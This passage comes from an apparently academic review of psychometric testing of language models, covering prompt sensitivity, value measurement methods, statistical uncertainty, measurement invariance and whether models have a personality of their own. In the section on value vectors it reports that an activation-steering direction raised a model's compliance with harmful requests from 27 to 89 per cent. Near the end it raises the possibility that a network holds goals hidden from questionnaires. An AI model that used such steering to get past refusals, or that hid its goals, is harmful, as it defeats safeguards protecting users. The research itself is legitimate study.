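Huang's four models took the same questionnaire in the same 2,500 versions. GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied about twice as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so the questionnaire can't be the only cause of the variation. In Schwager's study, by contrast, scores for 12 of the 13 models shifted more on the Short Dark Triad than on the Big Five Inventory, which suggests that the size of the shift depends on the test, or at least on the combination of the test and those characters.

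A test might be unsuitable for language models because its items refer to experiences they don't have. Tosato and colleagues checked this by rewriting such items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers to the new questionnaires varied just as much as answers to the originals, so human-centred wording is probably not the main cause of the instability. The original items may still be unsuitable, because a model could answer an irrelevant question consistently.

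### When two prompts are equivalent

All these results assume that the wordings ask the same thing. Schwager and colleagues count prompts as equivalent if researchers might realistically use either one, and took most of their variants from published work. This standard is sensible for measuring how much a published score depends on the researcher's choices, but it doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

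The variants differ in how well they preserve the test's original meaning. Replacing the answer labels 1 to 5 with A to E doesn't change the question. The instructions are less clear-cut, since one announces a "psychological evaluation" and another asks the model to respond in a way that matches its description. People, too, might answer more guardedly if they believed a psychologist was evaluating them. In the original description, Antonia sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, but one rewrite gives her "financial struggles" and the "heavy weight of economic pressure". It would be appropriate for a model to portray the second Antonia as more anxious. Such changes in meaning probably had little effect on the main result, because the wording of descriptions moved the answers relatively little.

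Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases and then check them by hand. Huang and colleagues found that a machine translation had turned "a little agree" into the Korean for "hardly agree". Subtler changes are easier to miss. When Tosato and colleagues adapted the Big Five Inventory for language models, "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question", which sounds more like gullibility than agreeableness. They present the adapted questionnaire as a preliminary check, but a similar change of meaning in a set of paraphrases would look like inconsistency in the model.

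Researchers can't use the model's answers to decide whether two prompts are equivalent. If prompts counted as equivalent only when the model answered them alike, every model would be perfectly consistent by definition. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a personality item has no right answer that could identify the better prompt. On a factual test, a researcher can prefer the wording that produces the most right answers, and *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that models playing characters were less accurate on multiple-choice questions in the settings where their answers were unstable.

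Giving the same wordings to people would provide an independent check. If rewording an item shifts people's answers too, it has probably changed the question, but if only the model's answers shift, the problem is more likely to lie with the model. Some shift should be expected in people as well, because the order of response options can affect their survey answers, even if it hardly affects their personality scores. None of the four main studies gave its own set of wordings to people. Without that comparison, the clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from changes to the option labels, because relabeling the options doesn't change what the question means.

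## Comparing models and comparing tests

People who test language models usually want to make a comparison. They may ask whether one model is more extraverted than another, whether one questionnaire works better than another, or whether a model is more agreeable than most people. They can make only some of these comparisons from a given table of scores, depending on what each row represents.

| Stance | Model with model | Test with test | Model with human |
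|---|---|---|---|
| Single-entity | Which model scores higher by default, if all models get the same wordings, the scoring removes response bias and the gap holds across wordings | Whether two tests rank models alike, if there are many unrelated models. Which test is more valid, only with an independent outside criterion | Where a model stands among people, if the constructs are equivalent, the test is invariant and suitable norms exist |
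| Population | Which model plays requested characters more accurately, if both play the same characters with the same wordings | Whether two tests rank one model's characters alike, for that model and those characters only | Whether characters answer as matched people do, if those people took the same test |
| Hybrid | Which model is more consistent, if both get the same equivalent wordings | Which test gives steadier scores, if several models take both and the tests have similar lengths and scales | Whether rewording affects a model more than people, if people answer the same wordings |

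In their review, Ye and colleagues argue that testing many models at default settings allows comparisons between tests, that role-play allows comparisons between models as role-players, and that rewording gives some information about both.

The first claim is right, but researchers can also compare tests without relying on default settings. Serapio-García and colleagues compared two Big Five tests using 1,250 role-played profiles, which gave them far more rows of data than a typical collection of models would, though their result concerns one model's characters and not different chatbots. Default settings also allow comparisons between models, which most people who give chatbots questionnaires want to make.

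Agreement between two tests doesn't make either of them valid. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a new benchmark for general intelligence that correlates with older ones meant to measure the same thing. All of them might reflect only how much computing power went into training. Personality tests have the same problem, since a single component accounts for much of the difference between models on 45 questionnaires. To decide which of two tests is better, a researcher needs a criterion that doesn't depend on either.

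The claim about role-play holds if the researcher compares each character's score with the profile requested in the prompt. Comparing alphas would be misleading, because a model can get a higher alpha by exaggerating every character's traits.

The hybrid stance serves both purposes, but comparing tests by the spread of their scores can be misleading. A 60-item scale averages out more noise than a six-item scale, so its scores can vary less even if its items are no better suited to language models.

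### Measuring values from free text

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, compared three tests of values at default settings. One was their own method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which infers values from what a model writes instead of asking it to rate itself. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes five open-ended questions for each value, and the model being tested answers them. One question about self-direction asks whether to follow your own path or the team's plan when you disagree about a project.
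2. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the answers in chunks of up to 250 tokens and turns them into short, self-contained statements, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities".
3. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra training judges whether each statement is relevant to each value. If it is, the scorer estimates the probabilities that the statement supports the value, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition.
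4. The average of these scores is the model's score for that value, from −1 to +1.

Suppose an answer yields three statements. For self-direction, the scorer gives the first an 85 per cent probability of support and 5 per cent of opposition, for a score of +0.80. It gives the second 10 per cent for support and 60 per cent for opposition, for a score of −0.50. The third is irrelevant to self-direction and gets no score. The model's self-direction score is the average of the two scores, (0.80 − 0.50) / 2 = +0.15.

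Ye and colleagues tested the scorer on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values that they had kept out of its training. It classified relevance correctly in 90.0 per cent of cases and support or opposition in 91.5 per cent, and did better than GPT-4 Turbo on both. Four students trained in psychology checked 88 statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from people's blogs, and found that 88 to 96 per cent met each of three quality criteria. Neither check used text written by the models under test.

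The final average measures how strongly a model supports a value when it comes up, not how often it comes up. A model that constantly mentions security can get the same score as one that mentions it once. Schwartz's corrected scores measure how important security is relative to other values. Two tests can therefore both produce a "security" score without measuring the same quantity.

### GPV against a questionnaire and ValueBench

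The other two tests were ordinary questionnaires and ValueBench, an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers. ValueBench turns questionnaire items into requests for advice, such as "Should I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities?", and a language model rates how far the answer leans towards yes. The researchers gave all three tests to 17 models, covering four value systems: Schwartz's ten values, Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, an inventory of life values, and a scale measuring the need for order and certainty.

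With GPV, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle generally correlated positively across the 17 models and distant ones negatively, as the theory predicts. With the questionnaire and ValueBench, nearly all the values correlated positively, as they would if response bias were present. Subtracting each model's average rating did not produce the pattern the theory predicts.

The researchers also picked four pairs of values from different systems that ought to correlate positively:

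| Pair | Questionnaire | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV did best on three of the four pairs. Lin takes its results as a sign that human theories of values may fit language models better than questionnaires suggest, and that the apparent poor fit may come from the testing method.

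The scorer is another possible explanation. It learned in training which values go together, and Ye and colleagues themselves suggest that this makes GPV's results more coherent. If the scorer treats most statements in favour of individualism as also favouring self-direction, the two scores will rise together across models even if the models' answers contain no such link. The questionnaire has no comparable advantage, because it doesn't count one answer towards several values. If different people scored each value by hand, their scores would show how much of the 0.57 comes from the models' text.

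The researchers used people's blogs to compare GPV with a dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value and doesn't use this knowledge. Across up to 791 blogs, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 on Schwartz's four broad groups of values. As the researchers point out, the dictionary misses values expressed in other words, but such low correlations give GPV little support.

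They also report that 86.8 per cent of the scores for models' individual statements pointed in the same direction as the model's average, which they describe as stability. But all 17 models fell on the same side on seven of Schwartz's ten values, all supporting security, for example, and all opposing conformity. Shuffling the statements among the models would barely change the agreement on these seven values, which supply 91 per cent of the scores. The figure shows that models tend to express the same widely approved values, not that GPV can tell models apart.

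### Predicting which model is safer

Ye and colleagues also compared the tests against an outside criterion, a safety benchmark called SALAD-Bench. They trained a simple classifier to predict from two models' value scores which model did better on the benchmark. They split the 17 models at random into nine for training, four for choosing the best version of the classifier and four for testing, and repeated this 30 times. The classifier was right 85.6 per cent of the time with GPV scores, 67.8 per cent with ValueBench and 56.7 per cent with questionnaires, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

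The 85.6 per cent is the best result from 15 combinations of the four value systems, and it comes from Hofstede's dimensions alone. Schwartz's values alone and all four systems together each reached 73 per cent, and the average of the 15 results was about 71 per cent. The researchers used the best combination for the other tests too, so picking the best result probably inflates all three figures.

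The choice of text, however, clearly favours GPV. For this comparison, the researchers scored the models' replies to 100 prompts from the safety benchmark's dataset, while the other two tests used their usual items. GPV therefore had samples of the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A model that helps with a harmful request writes different things from one that refuses, and a classifier could detect this even if the scores were a poor measure of the model's values elsewhere. Scoring replies to GPT-4o's general questions instead would have separated the benefit of the method from the benefit of the text.

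The evidence that the questionnaires are flawed is stronger than the evidence that GPV is better. The questionnaires' nearly uniform positive correlations match the response bias that other researchers have found with different models and tests. GPV may well be better, since it uses text closer to ordinary use, but its scorer and its source of text both gave it an advantage in the comparison.

Another recent comparison suggests that questionnaires and free text measure different things. *STONIC* (2026) presents the same situations to 35 model configurations in several answer formats and keeps the results separate instead of averaging them. In *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), the median within-model rank correlation between answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and free-text replies was only 0.04, based on 14 cases. This shows that one format can't replace the other, but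 not which is the better measure.

### The cost of having few models

Seventeen rows are very few for comparing tests. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50 across 17 models. To calculate a confidence interval, statisticians first transform the correlation so that its error is roughly bell-shaped:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.549

standard error = 1 / √(N − 3) = 1 / √14 ≈ 0.267

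The 95 per cent interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.267, or 0.026 to 1.073, which converts back to correlations from 0.03 to 0.79. The two tests might have almost nothing in common or agree about as well as two good questionnaires do in people. Narrowing the interval for the correlation to about 0.39 to 0.59 would take roughly 220 models.

In the table of value pairs, GPV's 0.65 for the first pair has an interval of 0.25 to 0.86, and the questionnaire's 0.09 has an interval of −0.41 to 0.55. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 17 models were unrelated, and six of them are different sizes of Qwen1.5. The safety comparison is even less certain, because four test models form only six pairs, so a single mistake lowers the accuracy of a split by 17 percentage points. The 30 splits also reuse the same 17 models.

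Small samples also make it hard to show that two tests measure different traits. Contreras concluded that the five factors of the questionnaire written for language models are distinct from the Big Five, because none of the 25 correlations between them was significant after correction for multiple testing. But the largest correlation was 0.53 in absolute value, and with 25 models its uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.77, so some of the new factors could overlap considerably with the Big Five.

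A researcher comparing two particular models needs enough items and wordings to tell whether one scores higher, but doesn't need a large sample of other models.

### Why a human percentile needs more than a score

Test makers usually interpret a person's score by comparing it with norms, the distribution of scores in a defined group such as English-speaking adults. If the average extraversion score in that group is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 0.8, a score of 3.6 is 0.44 standard deviations above average, or around the 67th percentile. The same calculation can be done for a language model, as Caron and Srivastava did for BERT and GPT-2. But the result has the same meaning for a model as for a person only if two other conditions hold.

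One condition is construct equivalence, meaning that the attribute itself is the same in both groups. The problem is familiar in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers have used questionnaires from one culture in another without checking that the concept existed there. Lin gives the example of a model that agrees with "I worry about the future". Human anxiety involves a lasting self, a sense of time and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. In their review, Ye and colleagues conclude from several studies of personality and values that the constructs are not equivalent in models and people.

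The other condition is measurement invariance, which requires that people and models with the same trait level have the same chance of giving each answer. In the equation for a single factor, both groups must have the same loadings λᵢ, the same expected answers aᵢ at a trait level of zero, and the same noise. Researchers often test weaker versions. Metric invariance requires only equal loadings, so that a one-point difference in the trait produces the same difference in answers in each group. Comparing the groups' average trait levels also requires equal aᵢ.

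Suppose people's answers to an extraversion item follow 0.9 + 0.7 × trait level, so someone with a trait level of 3 answers 3.0 on average. If post-training makes all models answer 0.5 points higher at the same trait level, a model at level 3 answers 3.5. These models can still be compared fairly with each other, because each gets the same extra half-point, but not with people. If the same shift affects every item, the model that scored 3.6 is comparable to a person who scored 3.1, which puts it at the 43rd percentile instead of the 67th. If models also had a loading of 0.35 instead of 0.7, a real difference between two of them would look half as large as the same difference between two people.

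*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests metric invariance between people and their digital twins, which are language models that play them. For one type of twin, the loadings of five of the eight neuroticism items differed significantly from people's. Two were higher in people and three were higher in the twins. Because the twins were playing people, the result doesn't show whether models at default settings would do better or worse.

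Psychologists disagree about how strict to be about invariance. Didenko and colleagues cite Christian Welzel and others, who argue that full invariance is too strict a requirement for comparing cultures, and Bart Meuleman and others, who respond that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. They also cite an analysis showing that Welzel's own index of emancipative values is not invariant across countries. Didenko and colleagues' test for models draws on that index. If a test works differently in different countries, a model's "human percentile" also depends on which humans supplied the norms.

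Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's overall score without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to start conversations could raise its answer to one extraversion item without changing the rest of its behaviour.

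Some studies compare models with people without giving the model a percentile rank among them. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models receive each of 272 people's answers to one of seven questionnaires and answer the other six as that person. The paper then compares the correlations between scales in the models' answers with those in the people's own answers. This population-stance design tests whether a model reproduces how traits correlate across those people.

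### No settled population of models

Comparing a model with other models instead of people would avoid some of these problems, but researchers have no agreed group of models to use. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which came from a small number of pre-trained models. Some were specialised for tasks such as writing code.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a model's percentile. In a hypothetical collection of 100 models, 60 are slightly modified copies of one original and score 3.4 on extraversion. Of the other 40, ten score below 3.5 and 30 score above it. A new model that scores 3.5 scores higher than 70 per cent of the collection. If the 60 copies count as one model, it scores higher than only 11 of 41, or 27 per cent.

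Meyer and colleagues treated different sizes of the same model as separate respondents because developers train them separately, but they leave open what counts as an individual model. A researcher studying what the public encounters might instead weight models by number of users. However models are counted, new releases would soon make any norms outdated.

A researcher can still report where a model ranks in a named list of models, but that ranking doesn't support claims about language models in general.

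### A worked comparison of two models

Suppose a researcher gives models A and B a balanced extraversion questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5 with response bias removed. Both models first answer it at default settings, in the same 20 wordings. They then answer it in one wording while playing the same 50 characters, whose requested extraversion scores are spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All the numbers are invented.

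| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at default settings | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Standard deviation across wordings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average distance from the requested score in role-play | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Model A scores 0.3 points higher than the other model with the default wording, but scores vary by more than that across wordings. Whether the difference can be trusted depends on whether changing the wording shifts both models' scores in the same way.

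If a wording that raises A's score usually raises B's by a similar amount, the gap between the scores may be fairly steady. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings and follows a bell curve, A scores higher with about 93 per cent of wordings, and the average gap has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. The researcher can then conclude that A scores higher on this test by default, although neither model has a stable score.

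If the wordings affect the models independently, the standard deviation of the gap is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. A scores higher with only about two thirds of wordings, and the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.63, so the researcher can't be confident that A would still score higher on average with other wordings. If the scores came from two separate studies that each used one wording of their own, B would also come out ahead about a third of the time, even if both models react to wordings in the same way.

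Some evidence suggests that models' rankings can stay similar even when their scores change. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 224 scenarios in which both options were defensible but expressed opposite values, such as obedience and autonomy. They varied the topic and whether the model gave advice, acted, chose for someone else or judged another person's behaviour. They also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at a second temperature. The models' rankings agreed more than chance would predict across every kind of change, but some scores shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale.

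A response bias could also produce this stability. The main study never changed the order of the two options. An automatic check could identify the option that earned a point in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of them it was the second option. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high on every topic and in both languages. A pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, but its details are missing from the records. The researchers plan to rerun part of the test with the options in both orders.

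In the invented case, B role-plays more accurately. Giving every character a 3 would miss the requested score by 1.2 points on average, so both models follow the prompts to some extent, and B follows them much more closely. This conclusion covers only extraversion and these 50 characters, and the researcher should repeat the role-play in other wordings before relying on it. A's higher default score doesn't affect this conclusion, and B's accuracy in role-play doesn't make its default score more trustworthy.

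The two models' scores have the same spread, 0.5 points, over the same wordings, so the models are about equally consistent. Two models are too few to tell whether that spread comes from a questionnaire unsuited to language models or from unstable models. A's score of 3.7 is above the human average of 3.25, but the researcher can't conclude that A is more extraverted than the average person without evidence that the test measures the same trait, in the same way, in A and in people.

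## Whether a model has a personality of its own

Saying that model A is more extraverted than model B by default assumes that each model has a default character for the score to describe. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, reject that assumption. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. An individual has a value or trait only if it persists when the context changes in ways unrelated to it.
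2. People's values do persist in this way.
3. The values a language model expresses change a great deal with unrelated changes of context.
4. A language model is therefore not an individual with values of its own.

They describe a model instead as a superposition of perspectives. The term comes from quantum mechanics, where measuring a particle in a superposition of states leaves it in just one of them. Similarly, each prompt brings out one perspective. Even the choice of language does this, so no prompt is neutral. A perspective is broader than a character, since an automatically generated log file has one too. If this view is right, the default settings are one context among many, and a model's behavior under them is no better evidence of what it is like than its behavior in other contexts.

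### Jokes, music and computer code

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Kovač and colleagues call ChatGPT. They gave it Schwartz's portrait questionnaire in contexts that seem to have nothing to do with values. In one experiment, the items followed a short conversation about chess, grammar, history, a poem or a joke. In another, they followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a kind of music, such as jazz or heavy metal. In a third, the researchers changed only the format, presenting the items as chat messages, a configuration file, a LaTeX document, or Python or C++ code. The model answered each item separately, and the researchers repeated every questionnaire with 50 orderings of the answer options.

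The conversation topic and the format each significantly changed the scores for all ten values. The music paragraphs changed all of them except power.

Kovač and colleagues express both these changes and changes in people as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest change they found in human studies was 0.53, for example in conformity between the ages of 20 and 28. ChatGPT's largest was 5.86, in power, when the format changed from chat to C++. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's values moved ten times as far, because the human standard deviation describes differences between people, while ChatGPT's describes differences between orderings of the answer options. A half-point change gives a d of 0.5 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, but a d of 5 if reordering the options produces a standard deviation of only 0.1.

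Their figures for within-profile stability, the correlation between a respondent's ten value scores on two occasions, are easier to compare.

| What changed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: one music paragraph for another | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| ChatGPT: one conversation for another, neither about a joke | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| ChatGPT: the joke conversation for any other | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| ChatGPT: one format for another, neither of them Python or C++ | 0.68 to 0.86 |
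| ChatGPT: Python or C++ for any other format | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Children aged 10 to 12, after three months | 0.83 |
| Soldiers, after six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| Young adults, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 |

ChatGPT's priorities changed more than people's do only in comparisons involving the joke or programming code. Across the other contexts, they were about as stable as people's are over months or years. Matching people over that long is a low standard for a change that takes a few seconds, but ChatGPT is still far from having no stable priorities. The joke is also a doubtful example of an unrelated context, because a playful conversation might reasonably bring out more playful answers.

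### How much change a trait can survive

The first premise may be too strict, because people also change with their surroundings. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued that behaviour depends mainly on the situation rather than on stable traits. He and Yuichi Shoda later described personality as a system in which different situations set off different patterns of behaviour. According to trait activation theory, a trait shows only in situations that call for it, so an extravert who is lively at a party may be reserved in a quiet place.

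A model's personality might consist of patterns in how it changes with context, such as becoming less benevolent whenever a question is presented as C++ code. But anyone who holds this view should be able to predict what the model will do in an untested context. Otherwise, the "personality" is only a list of past results. Kovač and colleagues describe the shifts they found as hard to predict.

People may also vary less than models. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave personality tests to people and models. The models' scores fluctuated significantly more than people's, and their answers were very sensitive to rewording. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's traits depend on its input and are not fixed as human traits are.

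The step from the third premise to the conclusion also needs a threshold, since stability comes in degrees. Nobody has proposed one, and it would be hard to set because there are several kinds of stability. When Kovač and colleagues compared six models across the five formats, OpenAssistant's average scores changed least, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the highest rank-order stability, and a fine-tuned LLaMA model had the most consistent priorities. Any of the three could count as the most like an individual, depending on which kind of stability is used.

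The models in that comparison are also old, and post-training may have strengthened the default character since. The evidence for this is mixed. Baselines were stable in *PTCBENCH*, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became more open and extraverted when the prompt placed it in certain locations, such as a vehicle or a campus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose training data had different content about AI. Post-training removed most of the resulting differences in Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. But adding the sentence "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" to the prompt still lowered all three scores, so the default depended on the prompt even after post-training.

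### Training a default and losing the range

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately created defaults by training separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. The training questions were about everyday decisions and had two reasonable answers, one for each side.

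The copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. The text they wrote in their own words also increasingly favored that side. Post-training can therefore produce a default that persists when the topic changes, which is part of what the first premise requires. The study did not test whether the default also persists when the task changes, for example to telling jokes or writing C++.

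The same training reduced steerability. At first, the models could follow either side when prompted, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the prompt asked for. They also could no longer identify which answer belonged to which side. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models only on that task, steerability rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the default stayed largely the same.

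This is good evidence that a model's default and its range are separate properties, since the default changed greatly while the range hardly changed. Some of the recovery may have occurred because the identification and steering prompts were worded similarly. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of commercial models train for many goals at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much range those models have lost.

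### Two ways of expressing a value

Another argument for a default disposition is based on a model's internal mechanisms. If the answers a model gives without an assigned role were just another role, the mechanisms that produce its role-play should produce them too. Different mechanisms would therefore mean that the default is more than a role.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026, first released in 2025), Han, Lim and colleagues looked for such a difference, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 26,334 messages from real chatbot users, each bearing on one of Schwartz's ten values. The model answered them once with no special instructions and once with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply expressed the value.

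As a model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. Han and colleagues averaged the activations for replies that expressed a value and subtracted the average for replies that didn't. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they call a value vector. They computed two vectors for each value, an intrinsic one from replies the model gave without instructions and a prompted one from replies it gave with instructions.

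The researchers also looked for the neurons that contribute to these vectors. A neuron is a unit in the network that adds a fixed direction to the activations, by an amount that depends on the input. They selected the neurons whose directions had the largest component in the plane containing the two vectors. They then sorted these neurons by angle into those that contribute to what the vectors share and those that contribute to what is specific to one.

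The two vectors for each value overlapped, and many neurons were common to both. The shared part seems to carry the meaning of the values. On a two-dimensional map of the shared directions for all ten values, similar values fell close together, roughly in the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. The directions in which the vectors differ did not reproduce the circle.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of one to the model's activations while it answered Schwartz's questionnaire. They did the same while it answered the questionnaire's items in free text, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. These are the average increases in the score for the matching value over five languages:

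| Vector added | Questionnaire, 1 to 6 | Free text, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector steers more strongly, but mostly on the questionnaire. In free text, the two are nearly equal.

The part unique to the prompted vectors seems to have little to do with values. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one gave a similar direction for all ten values. Adding the average of these directions made the model more obedient in general. On one set of harmful requests, with a system prompt that encouraged the model to comply, it raised the success rate from 27 to 89 per cent. The part unique to the intrinsic vectors was associated with more varied wording and with neurons that respond to broad context. For achievement, these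 neurons responded to mentions of personal projects and setbacks, even when nobody named the value.

The study supports measuring default expression and prompted expression separately, because they rely on partly different mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that a model has values of its own. The values' meaning is mostly in the part that the two mechanisms share, which suggests that a model has one set of value concepts and can draw on it in two ways. The researchers also found an intrinsic vector for every value, including opposites such as power and universalism. A vector for power shows that the model can express power without being told to, but not how much it favours power over other values, which is what a questionnaire is supposed to measure.

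The steering results also don't validate the questionnaire. They show that its scores rise when a researcher pushes the activations in a certain direction, but not that scores without steering reflect how active that direction already is. Both vectors raise the scores, so a high score could come from either mechanism. A better test would check whether models that express a value more often in ordinary, unprompted replies also score higher on it.

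### The assistant among 275 other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where a model's default character falls among the roles it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main dimensions along which the roles differed.

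The most important dimension was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was 3 per cent of the range from the professional end. On the next nine dimensions it was nearer the middle, between 27 and 50 per cent from the closest end. The default therefore has a definite position, at least relative to the roles on the list.

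This dimension probably comes from pre-training. The base version of Gemma 2 had nearly identical main dimensions. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete prompts such as "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions, including therapist and consultant. Post-training seems to select and adapt a kind of character that the model could already produce.

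Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no assigned role. The models stayed close to that region when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked whether the model was self-aware. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how close the next reply was to that region.

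The result partly supports both views. The default is a recognisable position rather than an arbitrary one, contrary to the superposition view, but the model's position depends heavily on what the user has just written. A questionnaire of short, neutral questions may measure the assistant when it is most stable.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, offers a way to reconcile the two views. It compares a language model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. One can sensibly describe the character's personality, but the author can write many other characters. On this view, Kovač and colleagues are right about the network, and researchers who treat the model as a single entity are measuring the assistant.

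Even with this distinction, researchers have to decide whether an assistant whose priorities change because of a joke is the same character in a different mood or a different character. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the assistant's personality fully explains what an AI system does. The network might have goals separate from the character's, and the character's answers to a questionnaire might not reveal them.

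### What people want from a model

Some of the disagreement is about what a model should be like. As Ye and colleagues note, researchers who want a model to be consistent treat persona prompts as stress tests.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that models should serve people with different values. It distinguishes three ways to do this. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a chosen population does. The paper also argues that a model trained so heavily towards one outlook that it can't adopt another is of little use to people who don't share that outlook.

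They suggest that developers may need to exclude perspectives such as hate speech, and that random variation in answers is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also see less need for pluralism in tasks with one correct objective.

Post-training may reduce the third kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to a 120-item personality test with people's, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. Post-training increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.51 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.29 to 0.56 for Gemma 7B. For GPT-3, the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they had a matching pair of base and post-trained models.

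None of this settles what a model is. Developers' goals determine what they should measure and which results count as good. Two developers with different goals could agree on every score a model receives, with and without persona prompts, and still disagree about whether to release it.

Goals do affect the first premise of the argument about individuals, though, because which changes of context count as "unrelated" depends partly on the purpose. A user's request to talk like a pirate should make no difference to the honesty or patience of a bank's customer-service assistant, but for a writing tool it is an instruction to change. Once a developer has specified the contexts in which a trait should hold, whether it does is a matter of fact. A model's trait can therefore be stable across a bank's customer enquiries but not across everything anyone might type.

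### A base model, a companion and a coin toss

The superposition view fits base models most easily. A base model has no default character, so it continues a diary as a diarist and a legal judgment as a judge. A researcher can still give it a questionnaire and get a score, as Caron and Srivastava did with GPT-2, but the score describes the kind of author that the questionnaire's text suggests.

The population stance also has trouble here, because a base model can produce many characters without being good at adopting one on request. Kovač and colleagues measured how far prompts that named certain values could raise those values' scores above the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap reached 0.68 for GPT-3.5 but was at most 0.09 for the base model LLaMA 65B. To produce a character, a base model needs to be prompted with a text that the character might plausibly have written or appeared in.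 Marks and colleagues note that even the assistant can appear this way, if the prompt is a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant.

Suppose a company sells a companion app in which a chatbot always plays Mia, a shy and affectionate librarian. Users never meet the underlying model's default character, so its default scores are of little use to them. The sensible respondent is the whole product, including the hidden prompt that describes Mia. A tester can treat it as a single entity and ask whether Mia stays shy across topics and wordings. The answer may depend on when in a conversation the test takes place. Users of such an app often discuss their feelings, and Lu and colleagues saw models leave their default character in conversations of that kind. Role-played characters can also fade as a conversation gets longer.

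To investigate whether Mia's personality belongs to the model, the company could run the same prompt on a different model. If Mia's scores stay the same, they come mainly from the prompt. If the new Mia is noticeably bolder, the original model contributed something of its own to Mia's personality, even though it was playing a role.

The last case is a model that answers every extraversion item with 1 in half of its runs and with 5 in the other half. It never answers 3, but its average is 3, and in classical test theory that is its true score, the same as for a model that always answers 3. Repeating the test only makes the estimate of this average more precise. The answers have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error of the average is about 0.37 after 30 runs and 0.06 after 1,000.

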